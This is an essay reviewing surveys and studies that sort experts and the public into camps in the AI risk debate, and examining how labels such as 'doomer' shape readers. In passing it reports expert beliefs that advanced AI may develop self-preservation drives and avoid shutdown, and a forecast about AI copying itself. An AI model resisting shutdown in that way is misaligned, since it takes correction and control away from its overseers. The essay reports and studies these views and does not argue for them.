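Field looked for groups in experts' beliefs about advanced AI. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field used the AI model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with experts, then reworded the top nine as beliefs.

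Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AI won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The last three columns of the table show average ratings.

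| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

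The two worldviews come from a diagram of correlations. Field connected two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance, and included only the five statements with the strongest correlations. The cutoff is low, and leaving out the other four statements makes experts' beliefs look more tightly connected than they were. One of the four, that some AIs may have welfare people should care about, was only weakly correlated with the rest.

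Many experts also held beliefs from both worldviews. While 77 percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, an "agent" belief, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a "tool" belief. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both. The two beliefs can be consistent, since a risk can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it.

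The experts also did not cluster at the extremes. Their answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.19. It would have been 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and about 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five options. A milder split, between people who somewhat agreed and people who somewhat disagreed, is still possible.

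The clearest gap was between safety researchers and everyone else. But safety researchers made up only 9.3 percent of the sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey. All nine of their average ratings match multiples of one-seventh after rounding, which suggests the averages come from just seven people.

Experts who knew less about safety research were less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. Reading one of four short passages about AI during the survey hardly changed anyone's views.

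No ethicist camp could have appeared, because none of the nine statements respondents rated mentioned bias, surveillance, labor or corporate power. Respondents still raised some of these concerns when they answered in their own words. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another described fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons as harms that slowly accumulate.

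### Five groups on Twitter

The project that compared Bluesky and Truth Social also analyzed Twitter. One of its researchers picked about 50 accounts by hand for their high-quality discussion of AI, then used data on who follows whom to find other influential accounts. An AI model scored each account's tweets for relevance, to keep out people who were merely popular. The researcher also removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which excluded Musk and Altman. The final dataset has about 400,000 tweets posted after 1 March 2023, with up to 1,000 from each of the top 740 or so accounts.

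An AI model summarized each person's views, and the researcher used the summaries to sort the accounts into five main groups:

- The "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" expects AGI within 5 to 10 years and thinks it could be catastrophic, but trusts engineering and good institutions to make it safe.
- "High P(doom)ers" think superintelligence will kill everyone by default, and want an international moratorium.
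- "Frontier Capability Maximizers" want to reach AGI by making models bigger and better, and to solve safety problems along the way.
- "Open Source Democratizers" fear that a few closed labs will control AI.
- "Paradigm Skeptics" doubt that language models will lead to AGI, and care more about present harms.

The first group can include people like Amodei, who warn about AI but also build it. The fourth is a separate camp defined by openness, an issue that divides most of the older camps.

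The Paradigm Skeptics group includes both ethicists and capability skeptics, whom the Washington Post's guide also combined in 2023. Someone who doubts that language models lead to AGI but isn't much concerned about bias doesn't clearly fit any other group.

The choice of accounts may partly explain why these two kinds of critic ended up in one group. A network built outward from 50 hand-picked accounts will mostly contain people those accounts follow, and many left-leaning critics of AI had moved to Bluesky. The sample may therefore have included too few ethicists to justify a separate group.

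Summarizing people's tweets about AI could also hide those who stand between two groups, because a short summary will probably keep a person's most typical opinions and drop the exceptions. The researcher didn't publish the size of each group or any measure of how well people fit into it. The results therefore show that five camps are one reasonable description of these accounts, but not whether three or eight would have been better.

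### Four boxes for employees

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 3,002 American employees in October and November 2024, and its report *From doom to zoom in AI* sorts them into Hoffman's four camps. It classes 4 percent as doomers, 37 percent as gloomers, 39 percent as bloomers and 20 percent as zoomers.

McKinsey defined each camp by a single statement about generative AI. Doomers believed it would not align with human values, however companies deployed it. Gloomers demanded that it be closely monitored and controlled. Bloomers thought developers should build it iteratively, with diverse inputs. Zoomers wanted to leave development to the developers, to maximize speed.

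A person could agree with more than one of these statements. Someone who expects AI never to share human values has good reason to want it closely monitored, and would then be both a doomer and a gloomer. A gloomer may also want a diverse range of people to have a say, as bloomers do. Slightly different wording could have moved many employees between the two largest camps. The doomer statement doesn't mention extinction, so the 4 percent are not necessarily doomers in the usual sense.

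Any survey that puts everyone in one of four boxes will produce four groups. An employer can learn from the shares which statement best matches its staff, but not whether employees naturally form four groups, two groups or none.

The camps did differ on other questions. Sixteen percent of doomers reported extensive familiarity with generative AI, compared with 67 percent of zoomers. But if familiarity rises steadily with enthusiasm, any way of dividing employees by enthusiasm would show a similar difference. The pattern is also the reverse of the one in Field's survey, where people who knew more were more worried. The two surveys measured different kinds of knowledge, and an employee can use a chatbot every day without having heard of scalable oversight.

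### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) avoided preset camps by asking an open question. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 7.6 percent started the survey, and the team analyzed 4,260 completed responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three.

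Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Another 4.5 percent named bias, the ethicists' best-known concern. A reader who had never seen a map of the factions would be unlikely to find three or four camps in this list.

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Merging categories would also enlarge the ethicists'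 share, since bias, privacy, inequality and training data together make up as much as 13.4 percent.

The UCL survey also asked only for a person's greatest worry. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities instead (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. But a journalist who saw only one of the surveys might conclude either that hardly any researchers are doomers or that almost half are.

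O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers may lack skill at forecasting, but still consider their predictions one useful piece of evidence. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey also expressed considerable uncertainty. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Optimists who took catastrophe seriously made up about a third of all respondents, and they are hard to place on a map that runs from doomers to boosters.

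In the UCL survey, researchers' views on whether AGI is inevitable only weakly predicted what worried them most. Of the researchers surveyed, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment, as the maps imply, but the difference was only 5 percent against 1 percent. They were less likely to worry most about hype (2 percent against 10 percent) and more likely to name privacy (5 percent against 2 percent), although most maps treat privacy as an ethicist's concern.

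Capability skeptics were common among researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, only 27 percent agreed that existing methods could produce it. All these answers came before the Riemann proof and the other advances of 2026, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

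### Letting the data choose the groups

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding groups that haven't been defined in advance. The researcher assumes that a population contains a certain number of hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A computer estimates those patterns and each person's chance of belonging to each group. The researcher repeats the calculation with two groups, three, four and so on, then chooses a number that fits the answers well without including groups that barely improve the fit.

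In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues applied this method to a representative survey of 2,700 American adults and found five groups that differed in how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About a third of people were skeptical, seeing high risks and low benefits. More than a quarter were ambivalent, seeing high risks and high benefits, and few were purely positive.

Bao and two colleagues later used a similar method on 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues give the results:

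| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, agreeing with AI's critics that the risks are high and with its enthusiasts that the benefits are high. On the AI Compass's axis from bad to good, they might land near the middle, next to people who expect AI to do little harm or good. Ambivalent and ambiguous scientists together made up almost 70 percent, so only a minority fit the positive and skeptical profiles, which most resemble opposing camps.

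Latent class analysis can't settle how many camps there are, because it can also divide a continuous range of opinion into groups. Like the AI Compass, these profiles combine different dangers, so a scientist who fears extinction could share a profile with one who fears surveillance.

### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out why people disagree about extinction. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

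At first, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1 percent. After the two groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, which still differed by a factor of more than 160.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. One of the best test questions participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

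The two groups differed more about the long term. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the skeptics putting the chance at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

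These skeptics were therefore not skeptical about AI's eventual capabilities, and many of them found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30. Whether these 22 people look like two distant camps depends on which question they are asked.

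The study can't show how common these two positions are, because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly and left out anyone in between. Members of the same group also disagreed about which dangers were most likely.

Recruitment can change the results of an ordinary survey just as much. In *Thousands of AI Authors*, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event before it began, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are also likely to be more worried than most.

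### The authors in the middle

Another way to look for camps is to study whom people work with. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This looks like strong evidence for two camps.

But they had defined the two sides beforehand, with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. They labeled a paper safety or ethics if it matched keywords from only that list, and mixed if it matched both. They based each author's label on all of that person's papers. Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed, but 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers were.

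The 83.1 percent figure seems to leave out these mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, and the three figures fit together exactly if one counts only links between two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. The overall rate would then measure how separate safety and ethics researchers are from each other, and ignore the mixed authors, who make up half of the field's regular authors. That share may be too high, though, because a single stray keyword can make someone count as mixed.

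Experts on AI risk often work on several problems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 such experts, 60 percent had expertise in AI's lack of transparency, 57 percent in governance failures, and 46 percent in AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. Counting only five of the study's specialties, the experts had an average of almost 2.6 each. An expert in both governance failures and AI that pursues its own goals could appear at both the ethicists' and the doomers' conferences.

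### How far the method decides the number

| Study | Whom it covers | Where the groups came from | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 AI experts | correlations between selected beliefs | 2 |
| Twitter analysis | about 740 accounts | AI summaries of tweets | 5 |
| McKinsey | 3,002 US employees | Hoffman's four camps | 4 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | answers in their own words | 51 categories, no camps |
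| Bao and colleagues | 2,700 US adults | latent class analysis | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 forecasters and experts | recruitment of people who disagreed | 2 |
| Roytburg and Miller | authors of 6,442 papers | keywords | 2, plus mixed authors |

The number of camps a study finds depends mostly on its method. McKinsey, the Forecasting Research Institute, and Roytburg and Miller all chose their groups before they had any results. In other studies, the number depended on which questions researchers asked and how finely they divided the answers. Researchers can even group the same set of answers in different ways. The first report on the UCL survey, by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025), compared "optimist" and "pessimist" researchers and found that their views differed, while the later paper sorted the same people's worries into 51 categories.

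The two groups in Field's survey also match the two in the forecasting study less closely than they seem to. Field's "tool" believers think people will be able to switch AI off, whereas the forecasting skeptics expected AI to displace humans eventually, but centuries later than the concerned group did. Combining the studies into one map of "the worried and the unworried" would merge a disagreement about control with one about time.

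The share of people between camps depends less on the method. At least a fifth of Field's experts accepted beliefs from both worldviews, about a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey were optimists who took catastrophe seriously, and two-fifths of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. These figures measure different things, but people between camps are not rare in any of them.

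It is still uncertain whether ethicists form a separate cluster of belief. Field didn't ask about their concerns, the Twitter analysis merged them with capability skeptics, and Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by topic. To test this fairly, researchers would need to take a random sample of people in the debate and ask them about AI's capabilities, extinction, present harms and corporate power. They would then group people by their answers to half of the questions and check how well the groups predicted answers to the other half.

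## Did the maps clarify the disagreement or flatten it?

A newcomer can learn something about the argument from a faction map even if it misplaces many individuals. In the spring of 2023, for example, both Yudkowsky and Margaret Mitchell criticized the pause letter. He wanted a complete shutdown, and she thought the letter ignored harm that AI was already doing. A reader who knew only that both disliked the letter might have taken them for allies, or for defenders of the AI companies. The labels "doomer" and "ethicist" are crude but sufficient to prevent that mistake.

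Long drew his three-sided map after repeatedly watching a similar quarrel. In the comments on *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, he describes two people who agree that AI poses real risks. One says the ship is heading for an iceberg, so there is no point in discussing how the crew treats third-class passengers. The other says the iceberg is science fiction, while AI may already be denying people loans and jobs they deserve. Each accuses the other of wasting time, and the audience gives up. Long thinks both are arguing in good faith. A listener who knows that one expects AGI soon and the other doesn't can at least tell what they disagree about.

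Maps can also show readers the financial and personal ties between groups in the debate. *A guide to the AI tribes* lists those between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder, married one of Anthropic's founders and joined the company in January 2025. The head of the foundation's grants for AI governance sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of the foundation's money, invested early in Anthropic. His stake is now worth more than $500 million, though he reportedly moved it into a separate nonprofit vehicle. A reader who hears one of the foundation's grantees praise Anthropic would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that the company is wrong about AI.

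A map may also help opponents find something to work on together. Murray, who drew the chart of timeframe against appetite for risk, suggests that ethics and safety share a concern about "lock-in", the risk that early choices about AI will be very hard to undo. An ethicist might worry about a biased system that every welfare office comes to depend on, while a safety researcher might worry about a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Bristow and colleagues independently list the same concern, which they call path dependence, among those the two groups share.

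### The case against sorting people

Bristow and colleagues nevertheless think that dividing people into ethicists and safety researchers does harm. They base their argument on ideological sorting, political scientists' term for forcing opinions into mutually exclusive groups. Scholars of conflict regard it as a risk factor for destructive disputes. When everyone belongs to one side or the other, it is easier to stereotype opponents and harder to notice people who agree with parts of both.

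Sorting also removes what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators", people who admit that the other side has a point. An ethicist who says some of the excitement about AI is justified may persuade other ethicists who would ignore the same words from OpenAI. Likewise, a safety researcher who scolds colleagues for dismissing discrimination can persuade those who would ignore an ethicist. If such people keep quiet because they think no one on their side agrees with them, everyone else will also think that no one does.

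A map of the debate could reinforce its own stereotypes. An ethicist who privately worries about extinction might read that ethicists consider it a fantasy and decide to say nothing. Her silence would then make the description look more accurate to the next mapmaker. Bristow and colleagues worry about this enough to advise readers who are short of time to skip their account of the stereotypes and go straight to the debunking.

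The collaboration data suggest that losing a few such people would matter. Roytburg and Miller found that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics research. When they simulated removing the 200 best-connected of 4,564 authors, the share of collaborations within a single field rose by almost 7 percentage points. They have no evidence, however, that a map has ever made a real author withdraw.

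Open hostility is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model rate how each safety or ethics paper in their collection dealt with the other field, then checked 272 of the ratings themselves. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged, meaning they ignored the other field or mentioned it only in passing. Another 59 papers tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 attacked the other side's whole way of seeing the problem. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

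These figures support Bristow and colleagues' view that newspapers and social media exaggerate the conflict. A newcomer who learns about AI research from a map of warring factions will expect far more conflict than the journals contain. But the most bitter exchanges took place in open letters and on social media, which the study didn't cover. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect the people involved.

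Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that when the camps ignore one another, caricatures persist, such as the idea that every ethicist denies what AI can do. They also defend some confrontation, because it can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative. A writer who insists that everyone basically agrees would also flatten the debate.

So far the prophecy doesn't seem to have come true. *A guide to the AI tribes* describes a safety movement that now worries about jobs and concentrated power. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites signs that ethicists are moving toward safety concerns. Researchers have also founded an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The warnings against the two-camp story may have helped, or the story may never have had much influence on researchers.

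### Do three or four camps escape the objection?

Bristow and colleagues argued against a two-camp map, and they reproduce several maps with more camps as an improvement. Part of their argument also applies to those maps, because each camp still covers enough different positions to leave plenty of room for stereotypes. Their nine disputed issues allow 512 possible combinations of answers. If two camps divided these, each would cover 256 on average, and four camps would cover 128 each.

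The argument about conflict depends more on how the camps are arranged than on how many there are. In Long's scheme, every opponent is an ally on some other question, so a doomer has a reason to keep talking to both boosters and realists. Hoffman's map has four camps, more than Long's, but they run roughly from fear to enthusiasm, so doomers and zoomers have almost nothing in common and the camps have fewer reasons to cooperate.

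A map can also return to two camps by dividing one of the old ones. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided his own community into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which doesn't want to race at all. He had good reason to do this, because people kept asking him whether he was "a boomer or a doomer", and people from both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement. He then helped promote a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, but none did. The distinction between the camps is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust those companies' promises about safety.

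Many commenters disliked the map anyway. One feared "reifying the groups more into existence". Another wanted the world to coordinate, but also wanted to invest in safety in case coordination failed, and thought a fairly responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. That position is coherent, but it has no place on Tegmark's map. A third, who apparently works at OpenAI, opposed the 2025 statement because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and because a ban might drive development into secrecy, and someone can hold both objections without wanting anyone to race.

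Tegmark's defenders replied that politeness was hiding a conflict. One wrote that the post broke up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who don't, and that confusing the two groups could get everyone killed. The most careful objector accepted that the disagreement was real and important but complained that the title invites readers to pick a side before they have considered a specific belief. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, also called his framing counterproductive and sorted plans instead of people.

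One reader did use the map to reconsider their allegiance to effective altruism. In a repost of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, this person concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement belonged in Camp A, and no longer identified with it for that reason. The reader already thought extinction was likely, so the map may only have provided the terms for a decision they would have made anyway.

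### Sorting arguments instead

A map can also sort arguments instead of people. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to break down what guests said about AI's risks on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a belief about causes or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where each pair first diverged.

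In the debate about existential risk, 40 percent of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts and only 11 percent about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. Readers of a map that labels LeCun a booster and Yampolskiy a doomer won't learn this from the labels, and may conclude that LeCun cares less about survival.

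The podcast also provides a little evidence against sorting people into camps. Before comparing arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues had to discard 40 pairs in which the same person made both the optimistic and the pessimistic argument.

Their figures probably understate the role of values in the wider debate. Fridman's guests mostly discuss science and technology, and the study compared optimists with pessimists. It didn't examine the dispute between ethicists and safety researchers, where Bristow and colleagues found a real difference in values. When the podcast guests discussed AI companions, they also disagreed more often about what is good, although the sample was too small to be sure. The method is also harder for beginners to follow than a map of three camps, because it produced a catalog of 70 causal stories for existential risk alone.

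Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about causes and forecasts, which evidence could narrow, may become conflicts of identity. If they are right, a map could do the most damage by leading people to mistake a disagreement about what will happen for one about what matters.

### Who draws the maps

Most people who draw these maps take a side in the debate, and some profit from it. Hoffman co-founded Inflection AI and is a partner in the venture capital firm Greylock. His map puts a ban at one extreme and full speed at the other, which makes continued development look moderate. Knowledge at Wharton describes his bloomers as "cautiously optimistic, driving forward while tapping the brakes", a description that would appeal to almost anyone. Someone who wanted a two-year delay could just as easily draw a map that put Hoffman near the reckless end.

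His interest gives readers a reason to check where he has put the middle, although he doesn't hide that interest and it doesn't make his descriptions false. The same goes for Tegmark, who belongs to Camp B and ended his post by asking people to sign its statement. He described Camp A as wanting its own "in-group" to win, which few of its members would say about themselves.

In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers. They call the reformers' worries "well documented and urgent" and the doomsayers' worries "hype". They attribute the doomsayers' views to philosophy, many of the warriors' views to money, and the reformers' views to their experience of injustice. According to the essay's title, all three factions crave power, but Schneier and Sanders never discuss what power the reformers might gain. Even if everything they report about corporate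 lobbying is true, they don't examine every faction's motives in the same way.

Justen discloses at the top of *A guide to the AI tribes* that Open Philanthropy funds Justen's employer. The guide covers AI safety in far more detail than any other tribe, as one might expect. It describes the ethicists' present-day coalition partly by its contempt for AI products, while it treats the safety movement's disagreements as serious debates. But the guide's embarrassing details about Anthropic concern Open Philanthropy, so the funding plainly didn't stop Justen from including them. The disclosure is most useful for noticing bias in how much space each group gets, which is the hardest kind to see.

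### What the labels do

The name chosen for a camp can prejudge the debate. Long looked for a neutral name for his third camp and tried the acronym SAFEr ("Skeptical, Accountable, Fair, Ethical") before settling on "realist". A commenter suggested "mundane-ist" instead, because these people think AI's dangers resemble those of any new technology. Others have adopted "realist" as praise for themselves. The full title of *An AI Realist Manifesto* includes the phrase "Neither Doomer nor Foomer, but a third more reasonable thing".

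Some milder terms have the same problem. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near term" can make people who care about discrimination sound short-sighted, even though discrimination will last a long time. "Long term" flatters the people it describes, and it may be inaccurate if AI escapes human control within a decade. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, it excludes harms such as a man's arrest because of faulty facial recognition.

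"Doomer" is the most disputed label. Obsolete, which draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, reports that many so-called doomers would rather call themselves safety advocates. Some people who work on AI safety in Berkeley use the word among themselves without meaning it as an insult. Outside those circles, it can be damaging. A guest on a podcast that Qureshi hosted called it the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, a word for pessimists who distrust technology and lack initiative. That description hardly fits the typical safety advocate, who likes technology, according to Justen.

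The label also combines two separate beliefs, that AGI is very near and that it would be dangerous. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Sacks had evidence, at most, that AGI was not very near, and he used it to argue against the danger. Long's map encourages the same confusion by defining doomers as people who hold both beliefs.

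*Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more generally that the label turns an opinion into an identity. A person who says "given the evidence I have, I think AI is likely to kill us" can change her mind when the evidence changes. If she thinks of herself as a doomer, changing her mind means giving up part of who she is, and perhaps some friends. Other people then define themselves as "not-Doomers", and both sides have identities to defend as well as opinions.

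### What descriptions of division do to readers

Nobody appears to have tested how faction maps affect their readers. The existing reading experiments on AI used other kinds of text. Field gave experts passages that mostly argued for taking AI's dangers seriously. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read articles that described AI in more or less humanlike terms. It also included a set of doomsday articles to check whether one reading session could change opinions at all. The same design would work well for testing a faction map.

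The closest evidence is an analogy from American party politics. In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) gave 1,587 Americans one of three articles presented as *USA Today* stories. One described voters as bitterly divided, another described them as mostly moderate, and the third was about a television program. People who read about bitter division saw a 3.6 percent wider gap between typical Republicans and Democrats than readers of the moderate article did, though this difference just missed statistical significance. They also rated supporters of the other party 3.6 degrees colder on a 100-degree scale, but their own opinions on issues like taxes and immigration were 4.5 percent less extreme.

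Levendusky and Malhotra suggest that readers disliked the angry partisans in the article and moved away from their opinions. In a follow-up experiment, readers found these partisans unlike themselves but typical of their parties. Prose guides to AI similarly introduce each camp through its most vivid members. If the analogy holds, readers will see the camps as further apart and like them less, while their own views become milder. That would suit a mapmaker like Hoffman, whose camp lies between the extremes.

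The maps could also make readers' opinions more extreme. Levendusky and Malhotra discuss a 2014 study by Ahler, who found that information about a divided electorate had this effect. They note that his participants had volunteered for political surveys, and that he gave them the information as numbers instead of through people in a news story. Similarly, readers of an AI chart on a specialist forum are already interested in the subject and see opinions as points on a square.

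Two other studies support the experiment's finding about perceptions. *Effects of Over-Time Exposure to Partisan Media and Coverage of Polarization* (Heseltine, von Hohenberg and colleagues, 2025) tracked the web browsing of more than 4,500 people in the United States and Poland for nine months. News about polarization, even from centrist outlets, did more than partisan news to make people feel far from the other party's members, but it didn't make them think society as a whole was more divided. In surveys from ten countries, *Why Are "Others" So Polarized?* found that people who read more online news saw wider divisions between parties but didn't hold more extreme views. That link could run in either direction, since people who see deep divisions may seek out more news.

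The analogy has an important weakness because Levendusky and Malhotra analyzed only people who already identified with a party. Most newcomers to the AI debate have no camp, and therefore no opposing camp to dislike, so a guide may do them little harm at first. But a quiz that labels them true believers or doomsday preppers gives them a side within minutes.

### Can readers take the lens off?

Justen anticipates much of this criticism in *A guide to the AI tribes*, which invites readers to choose a tribe, then adds, "Except please don't." Justen compares the AI debate to sport, with fans cheering or jeering GPT-5 depending on their team. The tribal lens helps people see what shapes a debate, Justen argues, but "it's also an important lens to take off" because nobody can weigh AI's risks and benefits well while ignoring the other tribes' evidence.

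One person who commented on Long's map felt "a little bit doomer and a little bit accelerationist" and thought most people were still gathering information. But Long's friend wanted to know which camp Long was in. Once readers know someone's camp and funder, dismissing that person's next argument is easier and much quicker than judging it on its merits.

The advice suits Justen's audience of new AI journalists, who would soon be interviewing the people on the map and finding out where it was wrong. A general reader may never meet an ethicist or a doomer outside the guide, and to take off the lens she would have to study the arguments she had hoped to skip by reading the guide. She may not even see the advice, since Justen puts it at the end, after the summary slides.
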